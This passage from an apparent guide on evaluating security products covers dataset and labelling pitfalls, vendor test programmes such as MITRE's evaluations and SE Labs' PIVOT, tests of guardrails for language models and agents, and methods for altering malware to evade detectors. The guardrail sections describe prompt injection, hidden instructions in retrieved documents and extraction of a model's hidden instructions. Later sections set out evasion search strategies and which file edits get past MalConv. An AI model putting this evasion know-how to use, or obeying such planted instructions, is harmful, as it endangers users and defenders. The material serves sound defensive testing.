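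The choice of training and test years can change which detector performs best. MalScan had an AUT of 0.42 when trained on data from 2015 and tested on data from 2016, but 0.83 when trained on 2017 and tested on 2018. It beat DREBIN in the 2017–2018 test and lost to it in the other three pairs of years. Chow and colleagues call this "temporal luck" and recommend repeating the test from several starting years, then reporting the average and the spread. That advice also applies to *TESSERACT*, whose main decay figures all use 2014 as the training year.

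Of the 42 Android datasets in the team's survey, 40 broke at least three of its recommendations. Most of the datasets predate the recommendations, so this is a harsh standard. But the findings mean that a good score on a well-known dataset, even with a proper time split, is weaker evidence than it appears.

### Labels from other antivirus products

Nobody can label millions of files by hand, so most large datasets take their labels from antivirus engines. The test then measures agreement with those engines. If a new product flags malware that all of them still miss, the tester records a false alarm. If the product is one of the engines on VirusTotal, its own verdict helps decide the labels it is tested against.

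This problem shows up when someone examines supposed false alarms and finds real malware. Arp and colleagues recommend manually checking false positives or a random sample of items. Waiting also helps, because engines' wrong verdicts get corrected over time. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier research in which verdicts took about a year to settle, much longer than the 90 days EMBER2024 allowed.

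The number of engines that must agree affects the difficulty of the test as well as the quality of the labels. In the large Android collection from which Chow and colleagues drew their apps, requiring four engines excludes more than 56% of the apps that at least one engine flagged. When the team rebuilt one of the two published datasets to require two engines instead of 15, the best detector's AUT fell from 0.84 to 0.77, and to 0.68 in the last 18 months of the test. Changing the requirement made no clear difference on the other dataset. The team recommends two engines, which keeps more of the difficult malware but also lets in more mistakes. *McNdroid* (2026), an Android dataset with apps from 2013 to 2025, includes verdicts from individual vendors, so a tester can check whether a result holds under several requirements.

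Files on which the engines disagree are hard to score, and many researchers leave them out. Joyce and colleagues did, as did Pendlebury and colleagues, who excluded about 13% of their source collection. Arp and colleagues say that testers must not remove uncertain items from the test data, and they are right, because a product in use will have to judge those files too. A tester who can't label them should at least report how many the product flagged.

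### The files that every engine missed

EMBER2024's challenge set contains the 6,315 malicious files that no engine on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that at least five flagged on a scan 30 or more days later. The model's average precision is much lower on this set, partly because the metric depends on the proportion of malware, which was half in the ordinary test and only about 2% in the challenge test.

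The area under the ROC curve, which does not depend on that share, fell from 0.997 to 0.954. This means the chance that the model scores a random harmless file above a random malicious one rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%. The files themselves are therefore harder to classify, and some formats are harder than others. With a separate model for each format, the area was 0.987 for programs built on Microsoft's .NET framework and 0.910 for Android apps.

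A company that already runs antivirus would buy a second product largely to catch malware that its current one misses, so a high detection rate on ordinary malware is poor evidence of what the second product would add.

The challenge set probably understates the problem. It contains only malware that the engines first missed and later detected. Malware that every engine still missed at the later scan is labeled "harmless" in EMBER2024. The challenge files also come from all 64 weeks, so the model had trained on other malware from the same months as many of them. Evasive files from after the training period could well be even harder to detect.

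### Anomaly detection in networks

The detectors discussed so far learn from examples of both malicious and harmless items, but a network anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued that this makes anomaly detection unlike the tasks at which machine learning had succeeded. Learning algorithms are good at recognising things similar to their examples, which suits a spam filter because it has examples of both spam and legitimate mail. An anomaly detector has to find attacks that are unlike anything in its training data.

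Sommer and Paxson gave other reasons. A wrong alert has far worse consequences than a bad shopping recommendation. An unusual event may be harmless, so an analyst has to work out what each alert means. Researchers also lack realistic traffic for their tests.

The complaint about data still holds. A test can't justify a complicated product if a simple rule also passes it, and Arp and colleagues found such a case. They re-examined a recording of a network of three computers and nine smart devices during an infection by Mirai, a program that takes over such devices. Kitsune, a detector made of 13 small neural networks, caught 88.2% of the attack traffic at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A rule that only counted packets in each ten-second window caught 99.6%. Almost any method would have detected the attack, because it flooded the network and harmless traffic seemed to stop when it began.

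The contrast with other learned detectors is less sharp than it was in 2010. Malware classifiers also face novelty whenever a new family appears. Learned detectors can also work well in monitoring when the task is kept narrow, as Sommer and Paxson advised. Google's reverse-shell detector is an example.

Their argument still applies in full to a product that promises to learn normal traffic and then find any attack. Testing such a product on known attacks is less informative than testing it on the buyer's ordinary traffic, which will produce the false alarms. The tester needs both, with weeks of ordinary traffic that include backups, software updates and the end of a financial quarter.

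### Who picks the samples

In April 2017, the news site Ars Technica reported on a dispute over test files from Cylance, which sold antivirus software built on machine learning. An engineer at a large company was comparing products and had received 48 malware samples from Cylance. Cylance's product flagged all 48, while competing products missed some. The engineer examined the files, concluded that seven were not malware, and suspected that Cylance had supplied files that only its own product would flag.

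Cylance denied trying to mislead customers. It said it altered known malware with packers, tools that compress or encrypt a program, to imitate threats that no product had seen. Attackers also alter malware this way, and a test with old, unaltered malware mostly measures how complete each vendor's list of known files is.

Cylance's reason for repacking was sound, but the method needs controls. Packing can break a malicious program and leave it harmless, in which case a product is right to ignore it. A product may also flag everything packed with a particular packer, which is another case of recognising the source. A tester can run each repacked sample in a sandbox to confirm that it still does harm, and can pack harmless programs with the same packer to see whether the product flags those too.

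Even 48 genuine samples would have been too few, because by the 3/*n* rule a product that detected all of them could still have a miss rate of about 6%. Rivals would also have had an incentive to choose files that suited their own products, so the buyer or an independent tester should choose the files and keep them from every vendor until the test is over.

### A test from the buyer's own traffic

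A buyer's own incoming files match the sources, dates and share of malware that a product will handle in use. The simplest design is to run the competing products together for three months in a mode that raises alerts but blocks nothing, while the existing defences stay on. The buyer uses data from the first month to set the thresholds and data from the other two to measure the results.

Scanning its own harmless files gives a buyer a good estimate of the false-positive rate. Testing for a rate below 0.001% requires 300,000 harmless files, which a large organisation can scan in less than a day. Many will be copies of the same few programs, so the buyer should count distinct files. The set should include software that the buyer wrote itself, since no vendor is likely to have trained on it.

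The buyer must record the product's verdict on each file when the file arrives. If the product consults the vendor's cloud, replaying last year's malware does not measure how well it detects new malware, because the vendor has had a year to add those files to its lists.

Misses take more work to find. If one file in 100,000 is malicious, checking a random thousand of the files the products passed will almost certainly find nothing. The buyer can instead copy the method behind EMBER2024's challenge set by keeping the hash of every file the products passed, looking the hashes up on VirusTotal after 30 and 90 days, and investigating any that several engines now flag. Looking up a hash does not disclose the file, but uploading a file makes it available to VirusTotal's paying subscribers. This method will not find malware written for a single victim, which may never reach a public service.

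A small company may receive too little malware to measure a useful detection rate. It can add samples from an independent source, choosing families first seen after the product's last update, and report the detection rate on those samples separately. It should still measure the false-positive rate on its own files. After the test, the vendors will want to know which files they missed and will add them to their lists, so the next comparison will need new files.

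## Reading independent product tests

Few buyers can run several products side by side for three months, so most rely at least partly on tests published by others. These tests differ in their attacks, who configures the product and who pays, and a vendor can usually find one in which its product does well. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks, an American security vendor, announced that it was leaving one well-known test and, in the same statement, listed its successes in two others.

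### The testers and who pays them

AV-TEST in Germany and AV-Comparatives in Austria test many antivirus products several times a year. AV-TEST gives each product up to six points each for protection, speed and usability, which mostly means avoiding false alarms. AV-Comparatives' best-known test exposes products to live malicious web pages. The lab also runs smaller certifications, including one in which testers try to disable the product. In Dark Reading's *MITRE Changes the Game in Security Product Testing*, the EDR vendor Endgame complained that such labs concentrate on malicious files and miss much of what attackers do.

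SE Labs, in London, also carries out whole attacks by hand. In the endpoint test that CrowdStrike advertises, it combined malware then circulating by email and on the web with intrusions using publicly available tools. SecureIQLab has begun testing products that guard language models. NSS Labs, an American laboratory, closed in 2020 and has since relaunched. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that the laboratory published a framework for testing AI guardrails in March 2026, with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. All three companies sell such guardrails. A separate section below covers the tests run by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs security programmes for the US government.

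Most commercial laboratories earn their money from the vendors they test. A vendor may pay to take part, to see data on the attacks its product missed, to use an award logo in its advertising, or to commission a private test. Vendors also paid for MITRE's early evaluations. These payments could lead a laboratory to treat its customers leniently, but selective publication may do more harm because it can mislead buyers even when every test is conducted honestly.

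A vendor may commission several tests of its product and publish only the best result. If the product detects 95% of attacks and the vendor commissions five tests of 100 attacks each, the best of the five will show a detection rate of about 97% on average, by chance alone. The vendor may also be able to choose the competing products, the attacks and the settings. A test report should therefore state who paid, who made those choices, and whether the tester committed, before knowing the result, to publishing it.

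Some product licences forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent, and others forbid comparative testing. In February 2017 CrowdStrike sued NSS Labs to stop it from publishing a test of CrowdStrike's Falcon product, arguing that NSS had broken its terms of use. A federal judge declined to block publication, and NSS published the results.

In September 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), alleging that they had conspired to shut out testers who did not follow AMTSO's standard. NSS's technology chief later told Dark Reading that laboratories should not have to follow a standard on what they test and how. NSS and CrowdStrike settled in May 2019. NSS withdrew its 2017 results and conceded that it had not configured CrowdStrike's product properly.

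CrowdStrike was right about the settings, but a vendor that can block publication could suppress accurate results as well as faulty ones. Before a trial, a buyer should get written permission to attack the product and to share the results with other customers.

### What compliance with the AMTSO standard shows

AMTSO was founded in 2008, and its members include both vendors and testers. Its Testing Protocol Standard sets rules for how testers deal with the vendors whose products they test. Several laboratories register tests under the standard, including AV-TEST and MRG Effitas, which appear in AMTSO's test calendar (AMTSO, 2026).

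SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) is a good document to practise on. It is the plan for a test of products that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. According to AMTSO's compliance record for the test (2026), SecureIQLab notified vendors on 23 March, began testing on 4 April and scheduled publication for 20 July.

**Compliance.** SecureIQLab states on the plan's first page that it designed the test to comply with version 1.3 of the Standard and that it alone is responsible for the content. The plan follows AMTSO's template, with headings for the vendors considered, timetable, funding, disputes and opting out. Compliance is evidence that vendors knew about the test and could object. It does not mean that AMTSO repeated the measurements, or that the attacks resemble those a particular buyer will face.

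SecureIQLab's test covers firewalls for language models, broader AI security products, and web platforms that offer similar protection. It excludes standalone firewalls for AI agents and tools that secure model training. A buyer who wants to protect an agent with email access will learn only a little from it. One scenario covers unsafe actions by plug-ins, but SecureIQLab says this does not evaluate full agent systems.

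The first eight scenarios concern inputs, and the next thirteen concern outputs. Others cover the documents that a model retrieves. A product needs only a fixed limit to block an oversized prompt or a flood of requests, but it needs judgement to detect an instruction hidden in a document. Two other scenarios check whether the application safely encodes web code and database queries that the model has written, and a well-built application could pass both without any help from the security product. Because the scenarios measure such different things, an average over all of them would reveal little about prompt injection, so a buyer should look for the separate results on direct, indirect and disguised injections.

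The testers prepare a baseline configuration and run a smoke test before the attacks begin. In the final report, they should describe that configuration in enough detail for a customer to copy it and state whether the vendor's engineers chose it.

SecureIQLab rightly tests false positives separately. It helps to check how many harmless prompts the testers sent, because under the 3/*n* rule a small sample can't establish a low false positive rate.

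The plan scores products on one set of criteria for security and another for operation, which includes installation, policy management and logging. If a summary combines the two scores, easy installation can make up for missed attacks.

**Disputes.** Vendors review their results and can challenge them before publication. This mainly catches mistakes that lower a vendor's score, since a vendor has no reason to point out an attack that the testers wrongly recorded as blocked.

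### How MITRE's evaluations produce perfect scores

MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use. Since 2019 it has also run ATT&CK Evaluations, in which vendors volunteer their products for a simulated intrusion. Trifiletti describes the procedure in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*. MITRE's analysts choose a real group of attackers and reconstruct its methods from public reports. A second team builds a model company network and carries out the attack on it step by step. A third team works out what a product should detect at each step and with what data.

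MITRE publishes the results without ranking vendors or giving them an overall score. In earlier rounds, it divided the attack into sub-steps and put the product's response to each into one of five categories, which Cyber Defense Magazine defines:

- technique: the product explains what the attacker did, why and how
- tactic: it explains what the attacker did and why
- general: it reports something malicious or abnormal without explaining it
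- telemetry: it records the event but doesn't mark it as malicious
- none: it shows no data on the event

Cynet, one of the participating vendors, explains that the first three together make up "analytic coverage". A vendor can therefore calculate several percentages from one set of results. In a hypothetical test with 100 sub-steps, a product that identifies the technique in 85, gives a general alert in 10 and only logs the other 5 has 100% visibility, 95% analytic coverage and 85% technique coverage. Vendors may also change their settings during the evaluation, which produces another set of figures.

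Several vendors could claim 100% in 2023 because they read the results differently. Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) reports that only Palo Alto Networks claimed a perfect score that year, but that CrowdStrike and Microsoft also advertised 100% under a looser reading. That reading counted some attack steps that their products had logged without raising an alert. An analyst may never look at such a log entry, so 100% on the looser reading doesn't mean the product would have alerted anyone to every step.

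Vendors made more such claims about the 2025 round. CrowdStrike claims 100% detection, 100% protection and no false positives. Trend Micro reports 100% coverage and protection, and notes that it got these results after configuration changes. Cybereason advertises 100% accuracy, but Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos were the three vendors whose products blocked activity in a test made up entirely of legitimate actions.

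The protection figures also come from very few trials. Forrester lists seven protection tests, but one was the test of legitimate actions, and MITRE dropped another because it was too hard to tell the attack from ordinary administration, which left five attacks. Even if these had been independent random samples, which they were not, a product that stopped all five could still have a true failure rate as high as 45% at 95% confidence (0.55^5 is about 0.05).

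Products differ in how many alerts they raise, which the percentages don't show. In 2025, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET raised only a handful of detections per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro raised hundreds. Forrester explains that the vendors with few detections had mostly merged related alerts into cases, and that the others may hide some low-priority alerts from analysts. Buyers should therefore ask to see what an analyst would have seen on screen.

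Test results also depend on which products the vendor entered. Trend Micro used its endpoint, network, cloud and exposure-management modules together, and Cyberani entered a set of tools from its managed service. A customer who licenses only the endpoint module will not get the same coverage.

MITRE announces the type of attacker in advance, and Techzine calls the evaluation an open-book test. In 2024 MITRE added harmless background activity to make the test more realistic. According to Techzine, some vendors responded with settings that turned much of that activity into alerts, which would have overwhelmed a real SOC. After that round, Forrester analyst Allie Mellen said buyers should not trust claims of 100%. In SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025), she blamed selective reporting, unrealistic settings and a habit of treating the results as a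 contest.

The raw results are still useful because they show what each product reported at each sub-step of the same intrusion. A buyer can compare products on the steps that matter in its own network, leaving out results that depended on a configuration change.

### Why vendors left

The number of participants in MITRE's enterprise evaluation fell from 30 in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* (Poireault, 2026). Techzine reports 29 for 2023, which barely changes the trend.

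Microsoft withdrew from the MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations in June 2025, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. Selvaraj (2025), in *Microsoft’s participation in MITRE ATT&CK® Evaluations*, wrote that Microsoft wanted to concentrate on its internal security programme and on new products. SentinelOne (2025) said it was giving priority to product and engineering work, and Palo Alto Networks gave much the same reason. Palo Alto added that it had detected 100% of attacks at technique level in the previous two rounds. It had little to gain from a third perfect result and could have scored lower, though its statement does not give this as a reason.

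Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, replied in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025). He accepted that taking part requires a lot of staff time, and conceded that MITRE, which makes the test harder every year, may have made it too hard. He also conceded that an annual forum where vendors helped set the test's goals had lapsed, and promised to revive it for 2026. Igal Gofman, a director of engineering at CrowdStrike, which stayed in the test, called the evaluations "vendor theater" that rewarded publicity over better security.

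Clancy thought the test might be too hard, while Techzine suspected that it had become too easy, because the average in 2025 was almost 100%. Both could be right. In 2024, about two thirds of participants detected less than half of the attack. When a test is voluntary and its results are public, vendors that expect to do badly can opt out, which raises the average even if no product has improved, so the 2025 average is weak evidence of how well the whole market performs.

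The most recent enterprise results appear to be those MITRE (2025) released on 10 December 2025. MITRE was already planning its 2026 enterprise round when Trifiletti described the programme in late 2025. She attributed changes in participation to vendors' product plans and the market. In May 2026 Field Effect (2026), which monitors customers' systems, announced that it would take part in the 2026 evaluations, but did not say in which round. It took part in 2024 but was not among that year's 19 enterprise participants, so its announcement may refer to MITRE's separate evaluation of managed services.

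### PIVOT

SE Labs began a rival programme in 2026, *Precise Insight and Visibility Of Tactics* (PIVOT), in which testers imitate known groups of attackers from the first intrusion to data theft or destruction. They record what the product prevents and detects, how far the attacker gets and what defenders can reconstruct afterwards. These records distinguish a product that stops an intruder at the first laptop from one that raises an alert while the intruder takes over the network. A plain count of detections could favour the second product, because a longer attack offers more to detect.

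Several of the rules address complaints about MITRE's test. SE Labs does not name the groups it imitates until testing ends. Vendors know roughly when testing starts and finishes, but they get no warning of individual attacks and may not use artificial configurations. SE Labs' *Inside the PIVOT Pilot* explains that vendors in the pilot could not retune their products beyond the updates that all customers received.

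Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet, Palo Alto Networks and Sophos have joined the first public test. Testing began in July 2026, and SE Labs planned to finish in October and publish in January 2027. Before publication, SE Labs gives the underlying evidence to analysts at Gartner and Forrester so that they can draw their own conclusions. This is a stronger check than relying on the laboratory's claims alone, but Gartner and Forrester also sell services to security vendors, so their involvement doesn't remove every conflict of interest.

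Vendors take part by invitation and could try the test in a private pilot first, so any vendor that did badly in the pilot could avoid a public result by staying out. SE Labs says the pilot included Cisco and Trend Micro, but it has not named either among the vendors in the public test. They may have stayed out for reasons other than a poor result, or they may have joined without announcing it.

SE Labs treats false positives as secondary in PIVOT, testing for them to make sure that a product has not achieved its protection by blocking too much. When the report appears, readers should check how much legitimate activity the testers ran.

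### Tests of products that protect AI agents

A filter that protects an AI agent is harder to test than an antivirus product, because the agent's own model may refuse the malicious instruction. If a tester plants an instruction in an email and the agent ignores it, the filter may not be the reason.

AMTSO adopted guidelines for testing agentic security products on 2 September 2026, according to its *Documents* page. The details here come from the draft its working group released on 18 June, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026). Six of the draft's fourteen named contributors work for vendors, and most of the others work for testing firms.

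The central rule for valid test cases is that an attack normally counts only if it can cause harm in the same environment with the product switched off. If it can't, the tester should not record a miss. Evaluations that measure only whether a filter flags a text, such as Shire and Kim's, would fail this requirement.

AMTSO therefore advises testers to run each scenario first without the product. Harmless tasks should finish normally, and attacks should succeed. Repeating this baseline after the main test is better still, because the company that runs the model may have updated it in the meantime.

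Models can also respond differently to the same input, so a single run is weak evidence. When this affects the outcome, AMTSO wants testers to repeat the scenario and report how often each result occurred, but it lets them choose the number of runs. The table gives invented results for one attack that a tester ran 100 times without the product and 100 times with it.

| Outcome | Product off | Product on |
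|---|---|---|
| The product prevented the harm | – | 30 |
| The product detected the attack, but the harm occurred | – | 4 |
| The model refused by itself | 60 | 58 |
| The attack succeeded with no detection | 40 | 6 |
| The tester could not determine the outcome | 0 | 2 |

Leaving aside the two unclear runs, the product reduced successful attacks from 40 to 10, which is a useful result. A vendor could instead add the product's 30 preventions to the model's 58 refusals and advertise 88% protection. That figure would credit the product with the model's refusals, although the model alone had already refused 60 times.

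The baseline matters even when the product blocks every attack. A filter that drops hostile text before the model sees it might block all 100 attacks and get credit for all of them, though the model would have refused 60 without it. Comparing the harm with the product on and off avoids this problem. The result also depends on the model, so a buyer whose agent runs on a model that follows hostile instructions more readily should expect different figures.

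A product can earn credit at any stage as long as it prevents the harm. For example, it might let a hostile email through but stop the agent from sending out a customer list. If it raises the alarm only after the list has been sent, AMTSO counts a detection, not a prevention. Where a product asks the user to approve an action, the report should state this separately, along with whether the prompt gave the user enough information to decide sensibly.

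Testers normally clear the agent's memory between runs so that one attack cannot affect the next. But in some attacks, a tool is harmless when the agent first connects to it and becomes malicious later. To detect the change, a product may need a record of the tool's earlier behavior. A tester who resets the product between the two stages does not test whether it can keep and use that record.

To test for false positives, AMTSO suggests using legitimate work that looks risky, such as an analyst exporting many records to an approved internal system or a developer scanning code for leaked passwords. Testers should report these results separately from the attack results.

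The draft leaves some decisions open and allows early tests to give every scenario equal weight, so leaking a meeting title could count as much as leaking a password file. It covers neither attacks on a model's training data nor a model's own resistance to manipulation when no security product is involved.

### Attackers who adapt to the product

None of the published methods above clearly measures what happens when an attacker studies a particular product's model and changes the attack until it gets through.

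AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives mostly test products against malware and malicious pages as they find them, without modification. Some of this malware evades detectors because its makers tested it against antivirus products, so a good score is indirect evidence that a product resists evasion. However, the testers do not alter the samples a product catches and test it again with the altered versions.

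The attacks MITRE uses in its tests closely follow public reports. Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025) compares the 2025 attacks with those reports and concludes that much of one attack appeared to come directly from a report on the same group's malware by Trend Micro, which took part in the test. Any vendor could read the report, so this was not improper, but a product that recognises a documented attack may not recognise its next version.

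SecureIQLab's test plan comes closer to simulating an adaptive attacker. In one scenario, the attacker extracts the application's hidden instructions to its model and uses them to get round the application's restrictions. This attacker adapts to the application's rules but not to the security product's detector. The plan also includes attacks in several languages and disguised forms. Testers can prepare many disguises in advance, but an attacker who sees the product's verdicts can concentrate on the ones that work.

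PIVOT's secrecy stops vendors from preparing for a particular group, and its testers carry out whole intrusions. SE Labs also promises that every product will face the same scenarios. This makes the results easy to compare, but it means testers can't tailor an attack to each product as fully as a real attacker could.

Testers could keep the comparison fair by putting the same effort into attacking each product, instead of using the same attack on all of them. For example, equally skilled testers could attack each product for the same number of days, with the same number of attempts. They would report the share of attacks that got through and the number of attempts each one took. This would cost far more than replaying one set of samples, and the results would depend on the testers' skill.

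The results would also go out of date quickly because attackers and products both change. In *The times, they are a-changing*, Liles (2026) argues for continuous independent testing, partly because AI agents have left defenders less time to respond to a new vulnerability. Liles works for Talos, the research group of the security vendor Cisco. Liles acknowledges that researchers still need to establish which methods work and what they would cost to maintain.

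## Testing a detector with malware altered to evade it

A tester can directly measure how well a product resists evasion by repeatedly altering malware that the product catches and resubmitting it until the product misses it or the attempts run out. The difficulty is altering the malware without breaking it.

### Why malware is harder to alter than a picture

Malware altered to evade a detector must still run, a limit that does not apply to pictures altered to fool an image classifier. Endgame's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* explains that changing a single byte can corrupt the file or stop the program from working. In the competition, contestants had to get fifty malicious Windows programs past three open-source models while preserving each program's original functions.

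*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the problem space, which contains the actual files, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a detector calculates from those files and scores. Software can turn any file into its list of numbers, but there is usually no way to turn a list back into a file. An attacker who works only with the numbers may therefore find a list that the detector would pass but that no working malware has. Deleting a feature is especially risky because the feature may come from the code that does the harm.

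A real attack has to meet four constraints:

- Available changes: the attacker has a practical way to make each change to the file.
- Preserved behaviour: the altered program still does what the original did.
- Plausibility: the file looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- Robustness to preprocessing: the changes survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of code that never runs.

Meeting these constraints often adds features that the attacker did not want. For example, adding one call to the operating system may also require adding the code that the call depends on. These extra features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side effects, can raise or lower the detector's score. Pierazzi's team thought it generally infeasible to calculate them in advance, but Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) later did so in *DroidBreaker* for the Android detector DREBIN, by matching each change to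 the features whose text it contained.

Feature-space attacks are still useful as a quick check. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists under the same limits. The detector is therefore safe from changes within those limits if a complete search of the feature space finds no attack. When the search does find one, the tester still has to build a working file to show that the attack is real.

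### The attack as an optimisation

Let *z* be the original file, *T* a series of permitted changes, φ the step that turns a file into features, and *s* the detector's score. Write *B* for a program's behaviour. The attacker's problem is then to

minimise *s*(φ(*T*(*z*))) over all permitted *T*, subject to *B*(*T*(*z*)) = *B*(*z*)

The attack succeeds if the score falls to the threshold or below. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) gives a similarly compact definition. Pierazzi and colleagues add conditions for plausibility and preprocessing, and Scano and colleagues limit the number of changes. No general method can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice *B* is whatever can be observed in a set of tests. If the tests are lax, broken files will count as successful attacks.

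A simple linear detector adds up a weight for each feature in a file and flags any score above 0. Suppose a malicious file scores 2.3, and the attacker can add harmless-looking features that each subtract 0.4. Five additions bring the score to 0.3, which the detector still flags, and a sixth brings it to -0.1. The file now passes, although it still has every feature that made it suspicious.

The constraints can change this result. If each addition has a side effect that raises the score by 0.1, the net reduction is only 0.3 per addition, and the attacker needs eight additions. If the program breaks after four additions, the score can't go below 0.7 even without side effects, and the attack fails. In a test in feature space alone, the attack would have succeeded after six additions.

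DREBIN is a linear detector of this kind. Scano and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of its weights and needed to change only one feature per app on average. They needed to change an average of 6.2 features against a variant that spreads its weights more evenly.

### Kinds of change

The simplest changes add material the program never uses, such as text from harmless software. Attackers can also edit descriptive fields in the file's header, such as its creation date or the names of its sections. Packing hides most of a program's contents from a static model. Attackers can also rewrite the code, for example by replacing instructions with equivalent ones, though a small mistake can break the program. Some Android attacks copy working pieces of harmless apps into malicious ones.

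These methods edit a finished file. Endgame points out that real attackers more often change their source code or how they compile it. A product that resists every edit to finished files may therefore miss malware that its author has rebuilt.

Hrdonka and Jureček (2026), in *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, measured which changes to malware matter for evading MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. Their generator alters programs in ELF, the standard format for Linux, using 12 types of change and seven sources of content to insert. MalConv detected 155 of the 160 malicious test files, and the generator got 105 of those 155 past it, an evasion rate of 67.74%. The researchers then restricted the generator to find out what had worked.

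| What the generator could use | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| All changes and all content | 67.74% |
| Only changes to sections and symbol names | 64.52% |
| Only wider gaps between segments, or segments in a new order | 54.84% |
| Only content at the end of the file or in existing gaps | 49.68% |
| Only rewritten instructions and registers | 0% |
| All changes, with mainly random bytes as content | 3.87% |

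Adding text from harmless programs almost anywhere in a malware file helped it evade MalConv, while adding random bytes of similar size did very little. MalConv had evidently learned to treat certain text as a sign of a harmless program.

The 67.74% figure is weak evidence about commercial products. The team trained this copy of MalConv on only 882 files, and Jurečková and colleagues cite earlier work in which such attacks were less effective against models trained on large datasets. The test set contained no harmless files, so the test couldn't measure the false-positive rate. Hrdonka and Jureček designed the changes to preserve each program's behaviour, but they don't report running the altered files to check this, and they leave further execution testing to future work.

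### Ways of searching

An attacker with full knowledge of a model can often use its gradient, which shows how much a small change in each feature would lower the score. In the linear example, the gradient is the list of weights, and the attacker picks the changes that lower the score most. For other models, the attacker has to recalculate the gradient after each round of changes.

A genetic search needs only the detector's scores. It makes many altered versions of a file, keeps those with the lowest scores, alters them again and repeats. Hrdonka and Jureček's generator works roughly this way. For each type of change and source of content, it makes ten versions and keeps the best, then takes the three best files overall into the next round.

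Reinforcement learning trains a software agent by trial and error. The agent receives a reward when a file it has altered gets past the detector, and it learns which changes tend to work. But *MAB-Malware* (2020) reports that this training added little to an older tool, Gym-Malware, which did almost as well when it chose its changes at random.

In a label-only attack, the attacker sees only the detector's verdict and so has the least information to work with. In the linear example, the detector would return "malicious" after each of the first five additions, and the attacker could not tell that the score was falling.

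### A test procedure

A tester can combine these pieces as follows, working in an isolated laboratory with the vendor's written permission:

1. Collect about 300 malicious files from varied families. Confirm that each one works and that the product flags it at the threshold customers use.
2. Decide what the attacker knows, which changes are allowed and how many queries the attacker may make per file.
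3. Make a trivial change to each file that alters its hash but nothing else of substance, and submit it again.
4. Make random permitted changes, with the same query budget as the real attack.
5. Run the attack.
6. Submit the results to the whole product, with the settings a customer would have.
7. Run every file that passed, and count it as a success only if it still does harm.
8. Report the success rate at several query budgets, along with the time and skill the attack required.

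The attacker's knowledge in step 2 should match how the vendor delivers the product. If the model runs on customers' computers, the tester should assume the attacker has full knowledge of it. If it runs only in the vendor's cloud, a label-only test is more realistic. Each query to a cloud product may also give the vendor a copy of the altered file. If the vendor adds those files to its blocklist during the test, later attempts will fail because of the blocklist rather than the model. Real attackers face this too, so the tester should run the test both connected and offline if the product allows it.

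Suppose a tester starts with 300 files, and 15 get past the detector after the trivial change. Random changes get 30 working files through. The full attack, with 1,000 queries per file, gets 90 files through, of which 60 still work. The correct success rate is 60 out of 300, or 20%, with a 95% interval of about 16% to 25%. Counting the 30 broken files as successes would wrongly raise it to 30%. Half of the 60 successes needed no skill, since random changes got 30 working files through.

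The query budget can affect the result as much as the choice of attack. When Scano and colleagues attacked one Android detector, APIGraph, their success rate was 66% with a budget of 10 queries, 77% with 20, 82% with 30 and 85% with 40.

### Checking that altered malware still works

The most common error in published tests is to assume, without checking, that a change meant to preserve a program's behaviour does so. Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023), in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*, checked this assumption for four tools that alter Windows programs. The researchers applied one change at a time to 100 harmless programs and ran each program three times before the change and three times after. A sandbox recorded the processes each program started, its calls to the operating system and any known patterns of behaviour. A changed program passed if at least two of these three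 records matched the original program's by 95% or more.

Adding content to the end of the file rarely broke a program, with 99 or 100 programs passing for every tool. The results of adding a new section depended heavily on the tool. Only four programs passed when Gym-Malware made this change, compared with 75 for MAB-Malware, 85 for Pesidious and 98 for the team's own tool, AMG. The team used harmless programs because malware may behave differently in a sandbox. Testing each change separately saves time, but it can't reveal problems that appear only when an attack combines several changes.

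Scano and colleagues tested Android malware that had already been altered to evade detection. They ran the original and altered apps on a real phone, because some malware detects emulators, and compared the calls each app made to the operating system. The table gives the number of apps that passed each check.

| Attack | Installed | Ran without a relevant error | Made the same calls |
|---|---|---|---|
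| DroidBreaker | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| AdvDroidZero | 66 of 100 | 42 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
| ADE | 100 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Every ADE app installed, but most no longer worked, which a tester who checked only installation would have missed. AdvDroidZero evaded DREBIN 84% of the time with 40 queries, but the team estimates that only 48% of attempts produced a working app that evaded the detector. The team multiplied the evasion rate by the average share of working apps, which assumes that broken apps are no more likely to evade detection than working ones. It was also comparing its own attack with its rivals'. Even so, the team's check of whether apps still work is much stricter than installing and opening them.

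Pierazzi and colleagues' own attack also needed repair. It adds code from harmless apps to malware without changing the malicious code, which should preserve the malware's behaviour. When Scano and colleagues ran the original software against DREBIN, it built only four of 100 apps, none of which ran properly. After two repairs, every app they tested ran, but some made different calls from the original. Their table lists 32 of 50 apps as passing the comparison of calls, while their text gives the number as 38.

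### An attack that learns from verdicts alone

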